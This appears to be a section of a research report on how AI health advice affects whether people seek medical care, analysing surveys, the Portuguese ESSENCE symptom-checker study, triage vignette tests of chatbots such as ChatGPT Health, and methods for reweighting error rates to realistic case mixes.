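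### Four groups of users

A person with a health problem either seeks care or doesn't. Comparing what people would do with and without AI advice therefore gives four groups.

| Group | Seeks care without AI? | Seeks care with AI? | Change in care use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either way | Yes | Yes | None |
| Neither way | No | No | None |
| Prompted | No | Yes | One more person seeks care |
| Deterred | Yes | No | One fewer person seeks care |

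Good advice often doesn't change what people decide. In Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026), a reporter describes how her husband spent a night in severe abdominal pain, updating ChatGPT on his symptoms. He recalled it "begging me to go to the ER", but he didn't want to wake his wife and baby for what he suspected was heartburn. At sunrise he went to urgent care, which sent him to a hospital, where surgeons removed his gall bladder. The advice was right, but he would probably have gone in the morning without it, so he belongs in the "either way" group.

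Other people can't or won't act on such advice. Kim, Parkhouse and Leung (2026), in *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, analysed 291 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for their own or a relative's health. One poster was reluctant to go to an emergency room, as ChatGPT had recommended, because of possible complications with workers' compensation. Anyone who stays at home for such a reason, and would have stayed at home without the AI, is in the "neither way" group.

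AI can still affect the health of people in both of these groups. The man who ate bromide was treating himself, and one of the Reddit users found an earlier appointment through ChatGPT instead of waiting six months. But only the prompted and deterred groups change how many people seek care:

change in number seeking care = number prompted − number deterred.

The effect on health also depends on how much health a person gains from each visit, minus any harm from needless tests or treatment. Suppose that among 1,000 people with a new symptom, 500 would seek care with or without AI and 350 would not seek it either way. AI prompts 90 others to go who would have stayed home, and deters 60 who would have gone. The number seeking care rises from 560 to 590. But if 9 of the prompted visits find something that needs treatment, and 12 of the deterred visits would have done so, three fewer people have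 such a problem found even though 30 more seek care.

Researchers can't tell from the totals alone how many people AI prompted and how many it deterred. The total would rise from 560 to 590 if AI prompted 30 people and deterred nobody, but also if it prompted 440 and deterred 410. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know something about what individual people would have done without AI.

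### What users say they would have done

The simplest method is to ask people what they would have done. To count the deterred group, West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* asked recent users whether advice from AI had led to any occasion in the past 30 days on which "you did not go see a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen". The 14% who said yes were claiming that they would have gone, that they didn't go, and that the AI was the reason, but they could observe only that they didn't go.

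The question about skipped visits allowed only yes or no. West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information* covers similar questions that also allowed "not sure". When asked whether AI had ever helped them catch a health issue earlier than they would have otherwise, 22% said yes and 19% were not sure. Some people who answered the question about skipped visits were probably just as uncertain.

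West Health also reports that 84% of recent users "still saw" a healthcare provider, but this appears to be the share who answered no. If so, the description is wrong, because people who had never planned a visit would also answer no.

The published results include no matching question about visits that people made only because of AI. The closest question is about catching a health issue earlier, but it covers any time in the past, not just the last 30 days, and people could answer yes without having seen a doctor. Subtracting 14% from 22% therefore would not measure the net benefit.

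In a KFF survey, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. That figure includes people who would have gone anyway as well as people the AI prompted to go. Those who didn't follow up include some the AI deterred and some who would never have gone, and many of them may have asked about something like diet that needed no visit. Among all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had used it without following up, so more than half of the young users did not see a provider afterwards. This could mean that AI deters young people from seeking care, that they ask about minor problems, or that they have no doctor to see.

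People's reasons for using AI give some idea of their alternatives. In KFF's poll, 19% of users said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. This second reason was cited by 38% of users under 30 and 6% of those aged 50 and over. West Health counted any reason, major or minor, and found that 14% of recent users had been unable to pay for a visit, 27% had not wanted to pay, and 42% had wanted help outside normal hours. Raynes and Maese report that among households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% among those earning $180,000 or more.

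For perhaps one user in five, the alternative to AI may often have been no professional care. This estimate is rough because people's reasons for using AI overlap and a person's alternative changes with the problem. Someone who can't afford to have a rash examined may still go to an emergency room with chest pain, and someone who asks a chatbot at midnight may be able to see a doctor at nine the next morning. By contrast, 59% of recent users in West Health's survey said they liked to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and many of them would presumably have seen the doctor anyway.

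### Where the 14 million comes from

West Health's projection that 14 million adults skipped a visit does not fit its headline number of 66 million AI health users, because 14% of 66 million is about 9 million.

The two figures have different bases. According to West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, 23% of all respondents had asked AI about physical symptoms in the past 30 days. Among recent users, the share was 58%. The share of adults who were recent users must therefore be about

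0.23 / 0.58 = 0.40.

The same calculation gives 41% for nutrition or exercise (24% of all respondents and 59% of recent users) and 39% for medication side effects (18% and 46%). The sample sizes are consistent with this: 2,407 of the 5,660 people surveyed, or 43% before weighting, answered the question about skipped visits. Forty per cent of 264 million adults is about 106 million, and 14% of that is 15 million, which matches the published 14 million allowing for rounding.

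The 14 million is therefore consistent with the survey's data, and the 66 million must come from a narrower measure of use. One likely explanation is that a list of topics reminded people of questions they had asked about diet or side effects but had not thought of as using AI for health. If so, monthly use under a broad definition is higher than the 25–30% suggested by more general questions.

Fourteen million people is about 5% of American adults in a single month. That figure counts people who believe AI led them to skip at least one visit, but it doesn't measure how many of those visits would have been worthwhile.

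### Memory and hindsight

People answer these questions after they know how things turned out, so they may misremember what they expected or intended in a way that fits the outcome. This is called hindsight bias. A woman whose cough cleared up may decide that she was never going to see anyone about it. If the cough turned out to be pneumonia, she may be sure that she would have gone if the chatbot hadn't reassured her. People who died or are still very ill don't answer surveys, which distorts the results in the opposite direction.

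Hindsight can greatly change how dangerous skipped visits appear. Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot and stay at home, and 50 of them turn out to have something serious. Without the chatbot, 20% of the 1,000 would have seen a doctor, and this share is the same for serious and minor problems. They therefore skipped 200 visits, of which 10, or 5%, involved a serious problem. If 60% of the seriously ill people later say in a survey that they would have gone, while everyone else remembers correctly, the survey results would show 30 serious problems among 220 skipped visits, or nearly 14%.

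Researchers have used the same kind of question to evaluate telephone advice from nurses. In *Impact of a telephone triage service for non-critical emergencies in Switzerland*, 242 callers said that without the service they would have gone to an emergency department or walk-in clinic. The nurses suggested something else to 114 of them, and 100 followed that advice. But the nurses also suggested emergency care to 42 of the 170 callers who had not intended to seek it. The service therefore moved some people away from emergency care and others toward it, as a chatbot presumably does. The estimate depends on callers accurately reporting, after speaking to a nurse, what they would have done otherwise, and six of them could not remember what the nurse had advised.

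### A before-and-after study in Portugal

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people what they plan to do and then showing them the advice. Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues did this in the ESSENCE study, reported in *From Advice to Action* (*NEJM AI*, March 2026). They tested a symptom checker, a program that asks about symptoms and then suggests possible causes and how urgently to seek care. Ada Health made the program, and CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network, built it into its patient app. Most of the researchers worked for Ada Health or CUF.

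Between November 2023 and October 2024, adults who opened the symptom checker stated what care they intended to seek. They then answered its questions, read a report listing likely conditions and recommended care, and stated their intention again. The app showed them links to services, such as booking a video consultation, only after this second statement.

The researchers looked for visits in CUF's records over the following 14 days and emailed a survey to participants who had none. Three senior doctors reviewed each non-emergency visit and decided which level of care would have been most appropriate: self-care, primary care, a specialist or emergency care. They did not know what the symptom checker had advised or what the patient had intended. All three agreed in 344 of 385 cases.

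In the main result, 29.8% of the 382 people who had a non-emergency visit with adequate notes had originally planned appropriate care, and 64.4% received it. Only 41% of the 717 people whose plans and behaviour were both known did what they had first intended. Primary care visits were much more common than planned (42.1% against 16.3%), and specialist visits were much less common (29.8% against 49.7%).

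### How much of the change came from the advice

The study had no control group, as Cotte and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody knows how many of these people would have changed their plans anyway. They might have done so because their symptoms faded or got worse, a spouse gave an opinion, or the specialist had no free appointment. If appropriate care would have risen from 30% to 55% without the symptom checker, the symptom checker's effect would be about 10 percentage points instead of 35.

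People were asked about their intentions a second time immediately after reading the report, and the share with an appropriate plan had risen from 30.0% to 35.3%. This rise of about 5 points is better evidence of the effect of the information than the full rise of 35 points, because illness rarely changes much in a few minutes and nobody had yet seen the booking links. The other 30 points or so came later, when the links, the course of the illness and other things in people's lives could also affect what they did.

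The fall in specialist visits is particularly hard to attribute to the advice. The share of people planning to see a specialist rose slightly after they read the report, from 53.0% to 57.3%. People shifted towards primary care only after seeing the links to same-day primary care appointments and video consultations, so convenience may explain much of the shift. The researchers had no data on who clicked which link, so they describe the result as the effect of the whole pathway, not of the symptom checker alone.

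Part of the improvement also comes from how the researchers counted people who answered "I'm not sure" when asked for their plan. That answer could not count as appropriate, whereas every actual visit was to some level of care. Of the 132 additional people with appropriate care, 29 had started out unsure. That may be a real benefit, but an unsure person who later sees a family doctor hasn't necessarily been corrected by anything. In a statistical model of who ended up with appropriate care, whether the symptom checker's advice had been appropriate was not a significant predictor.

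The emergency results show why researchers have to count movement in both directions. Of the 717 people, 96 (13.4%) had planned to go to an emergency department, but 152 (21.2%) went. Those 152 included 59 people who had planned to go and 93 who had not. The other 37 people who had planned an emergency visit, 38.5% of the 96, chose less urgent care. Doctors could assess 29 of those 37 and judged that 27 had not needed emergency care. Counting only the people who chose less urgent care would suggest that the symptom checker reduced emergency visits. Cotte and colleagues refer to "reduced specialist and emergency visits" in their discussion, although more people made emergency visits than had planned to.

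More emergency visits are not necessarily a bad result. Doctors judged 95 of the 132 emergency visits they reviewed to be appropriate, and 54 of those 95 were by people who had not originally intended to go. Some of these people may have been treated in time because of the symptom checker. Others may have got worse and gone to hospital anyway. Also, people who already plan to seek emergency care can only keep that plan or choose less urgent care, so we should expect some to choose less urgent care even if the advice has no effect.

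Participants were a small and unusual part of the people who saw the invitation.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 33,746 | 100% |
| Consented | 20,387 | 60% |
| Stated a plan and finished the symptom assessment | 16,159 | 48% |
| Answered the questions after the assessment | 4,812 | 14% |
| Enrolled after sharing the report and eligibility checks | 1,470 | 4% |
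| Behaviour known | 721 | 2% |

To enrol, people had to share their report with a CUF doctor, which someone who had decided to stay at home had little reason to do. Among all users of the symptom checker, the share planning to manage at home rose from 13.7% before the assessment to 16.9% after it, while among participants it stayed at about 7%. The rise among all users is uncertain because most never answered the question asked after the assessment. Still, it suggests that the study mostly missed the people whom the advice deterred from seeking care, who are most likely to be harmed by bad reassurance. The doctors also could not judge whether self-care was appropriate for the 50 participants known to have stayed at home, because they had no notes to review.

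The study probably overstated emergency use because it lost track of some participants after enrolment. CUF's records captured emergency visits well, but the researchers could learn about care elsewhere only from people who answered the email. Before the assessment, 13.4% of participants whose later behaviour was known intended to seek emergency care, compared with 9.4% of those who stated a plan both before and after it.

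ESSENCE therefore provides reasonable evidence that a symptom checker can change some people's plans within minutes, with a slight improvement on average. The much larger change in behaviour is at best an upper estimate for this group, and it is weak evidence about people who stayed at home.

### Symptom checkers and chatbots

A symptom checker is only a partial substitute for a chatbot in this kind of research. Ada's program chooses the questions and ends by recommending how urgently to seek care. Chatbot users decide what to mention and when to stop, and they may never get a clear recommendation. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Alateeq, Alruhaimi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 403 people in Saudi Arabia who had used AI for health. When asked what the AI had recommended, 32.8% said seeing a doctor soon, 27.5% said managing the problem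 at home, and 21.1% said they had received no clear recommendation. In another survey, *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, about four in five symptom-checker users who received a recommendation were told to consult a professional. Chatbots may therefore deter more people from seeking care than symptom checkers do, but both surveys rely on memory, and their questions and samples differ too much for a direct comparison.

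The conversational format may also affect whether people follow advice. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared two versions of a symptom checker made by their employer, Infermedica. Both used the same medical reasoning program, but one presented a questionnaire and the other used a large language model to hold a conversation. Among people advised to look after themselves at home, 85.4% of those who used the conversational version intended to do so, compared with 61.9% of those who used the questionnaire. Among people advised to go to an emergency room, 23.7% of conversational users and 10.5% of questionnaire users intended to go.

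If conversation makes people more likely to follow advice, it increases both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. But users chose which version to try, and only 31.2% of those who completed the conversation and 5.9% of those who completed the questionnaire answered the survey about their intentions. The difference in intentions between the two versions could easily come from who answered. In both versions, most people told to go to an emergency room did not intend to go, so researchers can't assume that people told to seek urgent care will do so.

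ESSENCE participants were also already using a private health network's app, where they could book appointments. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the same symptom may have no doctor and no booking link. Researchers can use the before-and-after method to study chatbots, but they should not apply the Portuguese percentages to chatbot users.

### Recording intentions before the answer

*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that, in research on using chatbots to assess symptoms, the evidence on following advice and seeking care came largely from what people said they would do. Stated intentions are an unreliable guide to behavior. In ESSENCE, only 45% of participants did what they had said they would do immediately after reading the report.

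A better study would ask people, after they type their question but before they see the answer, what they plan to do. The survey question should specify a period, such as the next 48 hours, and cover alternatives such as a web search, a relative or a nurse line. It should also let people give a probability, because many have no definite plan. In *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*, Tran, Gibson and colleagues (2017) studied 11,088 calls to an Australian nurse line whose staff routinely recorded what callers had originally intended to do. In 34.5% of the calls, the caller had not known what to do.

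That study is also a good model for tracking behaviour, because Tran and colleagues linked the calls to records of emergency visits, hospital admissions and claims for doctors' consultations instead of relying on callers' memories or one company's clinics. Callers followed advice to go to an emergency department straight away in 68.6% of cases. Those who had already intended to get emergency care were more likely to go, whether the nurse advised it or advised something less urgent. A person's original plan therefore helps predict what they do even after receiving advice. The study's main weakness is that nurses could not always ask about the plan at the start of the call, so the advice may have influenced some callers' answers. A chatbot study could avoid this by withholding its advice until the person has stated a plan.

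Randomisation would provide the control group that ESSENCE lacked. After everyone has stated a plan, a random half would receive the chatbot's answer and the other half would do whatever they normally do. Anyone who reports signs of an emergency would be sent straight to care. Suppose each half contains 500 people, of whom 200 plan to see a doctor and 300 don't, and their records later show the following.

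| Original plan | Saw a doctor, without chatbot | Saw a doctor, with chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor (200 in each half) | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Not see a doctor (300 in each half) | 45 | 66 | +21 |
| Total | 195 | 196 | +1 |

Splitting the results by original plan shows that, apart from chance variation, the chatbot deterred at least 20 people from making a visit and prompted at least 21 to make one. The total shows almost no effect because these nearly cancel out. The true numbers could be higher, because the chatbot may have deterred some people who planned a visit while prompting others to keep to their plan. The comparison also accounts for people who change their minds on their own, since that happens in both halves.

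To find out whether the lost and added visits were worth having, doctors would need to judge what care each person needed without knowing which half that person was in. They should also assess people who stayed at home, by interview if necessary, because this group will include those the chatbot wrongly reassured. Asking people what they plan to do may make them more likely to do it, so the researchers should omit the question for a random part of each half and check whether those people behave differently.

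## What tests with written cases contribute

Following a chatbot's advice helps people only if the advice is good. Researchers usually check this with written questions or vignettes (written patient cases with an agreed correct answer). These tests are cheap and put no patients at risk. They have produced the best-known figures on AI medical advice, including reports that half of all answers are problematic and that ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies. The tests measure errors, but several other things must happen before an error harms anyone.

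### From a wrong answer to a harmed person

For harm to occur, someone has to ask the question and get a wrong answer. They have to act on it, and nobody, such as a pharmacist or a spouse, corrects the mistake in time. The mistake also has to matter clinically. Waiting two days with a cold does no damage, but waiting two days with meningitis can kill. The number of people harmed is therefore

people who ask × share who get a wrong answer × share of those who act on it × share of those whom nobody corrects × share of those for whom it matters.

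Suppose 1,000 people ask a question and 10% get a wrong answer. If 40% of those act on it, nobody corrects half of them, and the mistake matters for a quarter of the rest, the number harmed is

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 5.

Here, an error rate of 10% corresponds to a harm rate of 0.5%. With other plausible shares, the harm rate could be ten times higher or lower. Some of the people harmed might have suffered the same harm without the chatbot.

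Each kind of test covers only part of this chain.

| Test | Is the question asked? | Is the answer wrong? | Does the person act on it? | Does nobody correct it? | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors rate answers | No | Yes | No | No | Rater's opinion |
| Triage vignettes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly, from the urgency of the case |
| People with vignettes | No | Yes | Stated choice only | No | Partly, from the urgency of the case |

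### Rated answers

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming study, which is a deliberate search for failures. In late 2024 the researchers put 222 questions to four chatbots, and doctors rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. The doctors judged between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of each chatbot's answers problematic, meaning worse than a specialist's written reply, and between 5% (Claude) and 13% (GPT-4o and Llama) unsafe.

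An answer counted as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. The instructions to raters included the example of advice to drink salty broth during an illness, which is fine for most people but could harm a week-old baby. An unsafe answer may therefore endanger only a few of the people who ask.

The questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", were short and gave little context. The researchers drew them from common web searches and kept only those that asked for advice, because these have the most potential for harm. Only one doctor rated the answers to each question, so the study cannot show how often a second doctor would have agreed.

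The claim that half of chatbot answers are problematic comes from a study in *BMJ Open* by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues. In February 2025 they asked five chatbots 50 questions each. Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% rated highly problematic, according to HealthDay (2026). ScienceAlert reports that the share of problematic answers was 58% for Grok, the worst performer, and 52% for ChatGPT.

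Tiller's team chose five subjects prone to misinformation: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They also worded the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2026). Some real users do ask leading questions, but nobody has shown that such questions are nearly as common in everyday use as in this test. The result helps identify weaknesses, but it does not estimate how often everyday answers are wrong. Some of the models were also old. PsyPost lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from November 2022.

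### Triage vignettes

The claim about emergencies comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch in January. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood results and vital signs. Three doctors decided how urgently the patient in each of the 60 vignettes needed care.

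The researchers then submitted every vignette in 16 variants, which gave 960 answers. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. Half of the vignettes had a single correct level of urgency, with these results:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Answers | Answers with the wrong level |
|---|---|---|---|
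| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 64.8% (all too urgent) |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 51.6% (all not urgent enough) |

The 51.6% is 33 errors in 64 answers, and those answers cover only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma attacks account for 28 of the 33 errors. The 16 variants add less evidence than 16 separate cases would, because changing details such as race and sex had little effect on the answers. A reviewer made this point in the published *Peer Review File*.

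After the first round of reviews, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health advised going to the emergency department in all 128 answers. It seems to recognise classic emergencies but can miss ones where the danger depends on how the illness is progressing. Pooling these answers with the 64 from the original four emergency vignettes would give an under-triage rate of 17% (33 of 192), but that figure also depends on which emergencies the researchers chose.

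The 64.8% over-triage figure averages two very different results. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34.4% of the cases that could be managed at home when the vignette included findings, and 95.3% when it did not. People at home rarely have recent blood results, so the higher figure is probably closer to ordinary use. Most of these errors were recommendations for a scheduled appointment, and none were referrals to an emergency department.

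### The dispute over the answer format

Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that this "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also argued that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users leave things out, so a test with complete information is unlikely to make the chatbot look worse than it is.

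Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection. They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The results for the same four emergency vignettes depended heavily on the format:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
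|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |

The models failed more often in free text than when they had to choose a letter, although free text should have reduced the failures if the forced choice had caused them. Much of the increase came from the scoring. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Two AI judges often scored this as "within 24–48 hours", which counted as under-triage, but a doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered the advice safe.

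The format had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment with an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues created themselves. Three of the five models chose the emergency department in at most 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended it in every run when they could answer freely. Bower is right that a single letter is not a conversation, but these conflicting results do not show that chatbots do better when they answer freely.

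A more serious problem for the 51.6% figure is that doctors may disagree about the correct answer. The doctor who reviewed the sample did not accept that a patient with asthma who can still speak in full sentences must go to the emergency department immediately. Ramaswamy's three doctors thought such a patient must, and their ratings agreed closely across all the vignettes. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate falls to 5 of 32 answers, or 16%, and all 5 were for a single condition.

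### Newer models

The closest comparison over time uses the same 60 vignettes and the original prompt. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT Health that ran on GPT-5-mini, and it gave acceptable advice in 80.0% of cases. The six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 81.8%, so more capable models did hardly any better on this test.

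OpenAI reports larger gains. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that doctors who compared 3,500 responses rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other doctors, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. In ordinary use, the share of health answers flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the size of the benefit is unclear. A fall from 10% to 2.9% would prevent a hundred times as many errors as a fall from 0.1% to 0.029%. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 models do better still on its test of difficult health tasks.

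Results were less favourable in an August 2026 test, *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026). *CARE-Bench* gave 11 models 123 cases in which the patient's information arrived in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend non-urgent care or recommend urgent care. GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 15.7% of the stages that needed it, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 19.6%. GPT-5.5 recommended professional care in 43.1% of the stages where it should have suggested self-care or first asked for more information, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 34.1%.

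With a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, GPT-5.5 missed fewer urgent cases but recommended unnecessary care more often. It missed 9.8% of urgent cases and recommended care in 56.9% of the stages that did not call for it. A company can therefore make a chatbot look safer on one measure by making it more cautious, but this also leads to many more needless visits.

When the right step was to ask for more information, the 11 models did so only 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. This weakens OpenAI's argument about follow-up questions, since a conversation can correct a poor first answer only if somebody supplies the missing facts. However, Hua and colleagues limited answers to roughly 225 words, which may have cut off some questions. Chatbots often put their questions at the end, and the ChatGPT answers that Pu and colleagues collected averaged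 377 words or more, depending on the model.

These results show that both under-triage and over-triage persisted in models released in spring 2026. They cannot be compared with the 51.6% to show a trend, because the cases and scoring differ.

### People with vignettes

Researchers wrote the messages in all of these tests, but Bean, Payne and colleagues had members of the public write them in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026. The team gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

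The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group told to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the web or relied on what they knew.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition, and did about as well as they did at choosing the level of care, which matters more for health. With 600 responses per group, each comparison has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the study could have missed a small benefit or harm.

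In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full scenario. One reason is that users left out details, and 16 of 30 sampled conversations began with incomplete information. More information was lost afterwards, when many participants did not include the correct suggestion in their final answer.

Participants were also poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that participants listed at the end. If people filter advice this weakly in real life, many will ignore good advice and some will follow bad advice. A chatbot's error rate would then be a poor guide to both its benefits and its harms.

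Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *AI in primary care*, attribute the poor results more to poor communication between people and chatbots than to a lack of medical knowledge. Newer models could change the results, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024 and all three models tested are now well out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users will do better with them. A model that asked better questions and ended with one clear recommendation could reduce these communication problems.

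Repeating the experiment with AI models playing the patients would be quicker, but it would not reliably show how people perform. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. The simulated results also did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 for a task, and they risked nothing by choosing wrongly. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, because they can feel it, or less clearly, because they are frightened. They might also ignore the chatbot and call a relative. The study is therefore better evidence about how people use information than about what they do when they are ill.

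### The same question can get different answers

Two participants in Bean and colleagues' study described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, a comment from a friend or relative raised the share of borderline cases with a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%.

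Answers vary even when the wording is identical. Pu and colleagues submitted each of 50 patients' questions three times, each time in a new conversation. They listed the diagnoses, tests and other clinical ideas that each GPT-5.3 answer added to the question. On average, two answers to the same question shared about 65% of the ideas that appeared in either.

They also compared ChatGPT with the API, which connects software directly to a model. Most large tests use the API because it is faster. The clinical content differed only slightly, but the behaviour differed more. GPT-5.3 asked the user for information in 54% of answers through the API, compared with 76% in ChatGPT and 91% in ChatGPT Health. With GPT-5.4, the API had the higher rate, at 77% compared with 52% in ChatGPT. Testing through the API may therefore give a wrong estimate of how often a consumer product asks questions, and researchers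 cannot correct for this with one fixed adjustment.

Because of this variation, a chatbot may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so a single answer reveals little about how often it gets that question wrong. Researchers can still estimate its average error rate well by asking many different questions once each, but not by repeating four emergency vignettes, however many times, because the results may be specific to those cases.

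### Errors compared with the alternative

*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared answers to questions about weight-loss surgery from chatbots and from people the study classed as experts. Raters marked 5.4% of the chatbots' answers as incorrect, compared with 17.3% of the experts' answers. An error rate of about 5% is an improvement if people would otherwise have relied on a source that is wrong about 17% of the time. Testing only the chatbots would have shown that they make mistakes, but not that they made fewer than the experts.

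Few triage tests include such a comparison. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's urgent advice line. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS checker missed one, a sudden form of glaucoma, and recommended a call with a nurse. Both chatbots overstated the urgency of a kidney infection that the checker classified correctly. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that the chatbots were more cautious.

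Nurses set a higher standard. For *ALLMTS* (2026), researchers at the Polish company Vstorm tested their own triage system on invented cases. A panel of five nurses chose the correct level of care in 94.4% of 50 scenarios. On the full set of 566, a language model without the company's system was right only 47% of the time and over-triaged 44% of cases. The model's low score partly reflects a harder task, because the cases were designed to test the guidelines that the company's system follows and there were 14 levels of care to choose from rather than four.

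### Reweighting to a realistic case mix

A test's overall error rate also depends on how many cases of each kind the researchers wrote. In October 2026, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reported 89% accuracy for six models, but 25 of its 50 vignettes were emergencies. A program that told everyone to go to the emergency department would have scored 50% on that test and close to zero among ordinary users.

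Reweighting can correct for this if the test reports results separately for each level of urgency. The method is to multiply the error rate at each level by the share of real cases at that level, then add the results:

overall error rate = Σ wₖ × eₖ,

where eₖ is the error rate at urgency level k and wₖ is the share of real cases at that level. The table applies this to Ramaswamy and colleagues' single-answer vignettes. The realistic mix is invented, but it follows the view of one of the study's reviewers that most consumer questions are not emergencies.

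| Correct advice | Error rate | Cases per 1,000, test mix | Errors, test mix | Cases per 1,000, realistic mix | Errors, realistic mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 64.8% | 267 | 173 | 600 | 389 |
| Doctor within weeks | 7.0% | 267 | 19 | 250 | 18 |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 23.1% | 333 | 77 | 130 | 30 |
| Emergency department now | 51.6% | 133 | 69 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 338 | 1,000 | 447 |

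With the realistic mix, the chatbot's overall error rate rises from 34% to 45%, but missed emergencies, the most dangerous errors, fall from 69 to 10 per 1,000 cases. Under-triage and over-triage need separate estimates because a single accuracy figure would show only the rise in total errors.

The estimates also depend on the mix of cases within each level. Missed emergencies fall to about 3 per 1,000 (20 × 0.30 × 0.516) if only 30% of real emergencies resemble the asthma and ketoacidosis cases and the rest are as recognisable as the textbook ones, which ChatGPT Health never missed. If nobody managing a minor problem at home has test results, the over-triage rate for that group is 95.3%, and the number of people advised to get care they don't need rises from 389 to 572.

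These figures apply to questions about symptoms, and only about one in five of Microsoft's Copilot health conversations concerned the user's own symptoms or conditions. If the rest carried no risk of a missed emergency, the range of 3 to 10 per 1,000 symptom questions would become roughly 0.6 to 2 per 1,000 health conversations.

Reweighting cannot correct for unrealistic wording, a forced answer format or a model that has since changed. It also assumes that real cases at each level are as difficult as the vignettes, which is a strong assumption when four vignettes represent every emergency.

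Researchers could replace the invented mix of cases by asking users to share their conversations, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did, and having clinicians judge how urgent each problem was. Many conversations would lack the details needed for this, so the clinicians would have to interview some of the users. A random sample of 1,000 conversations might contain only a few emergencies, so researchers should include extra cases that look urgent, then give those cases less weight in the analysis to correct for the oversampling.

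## Randomising access to a chatbot

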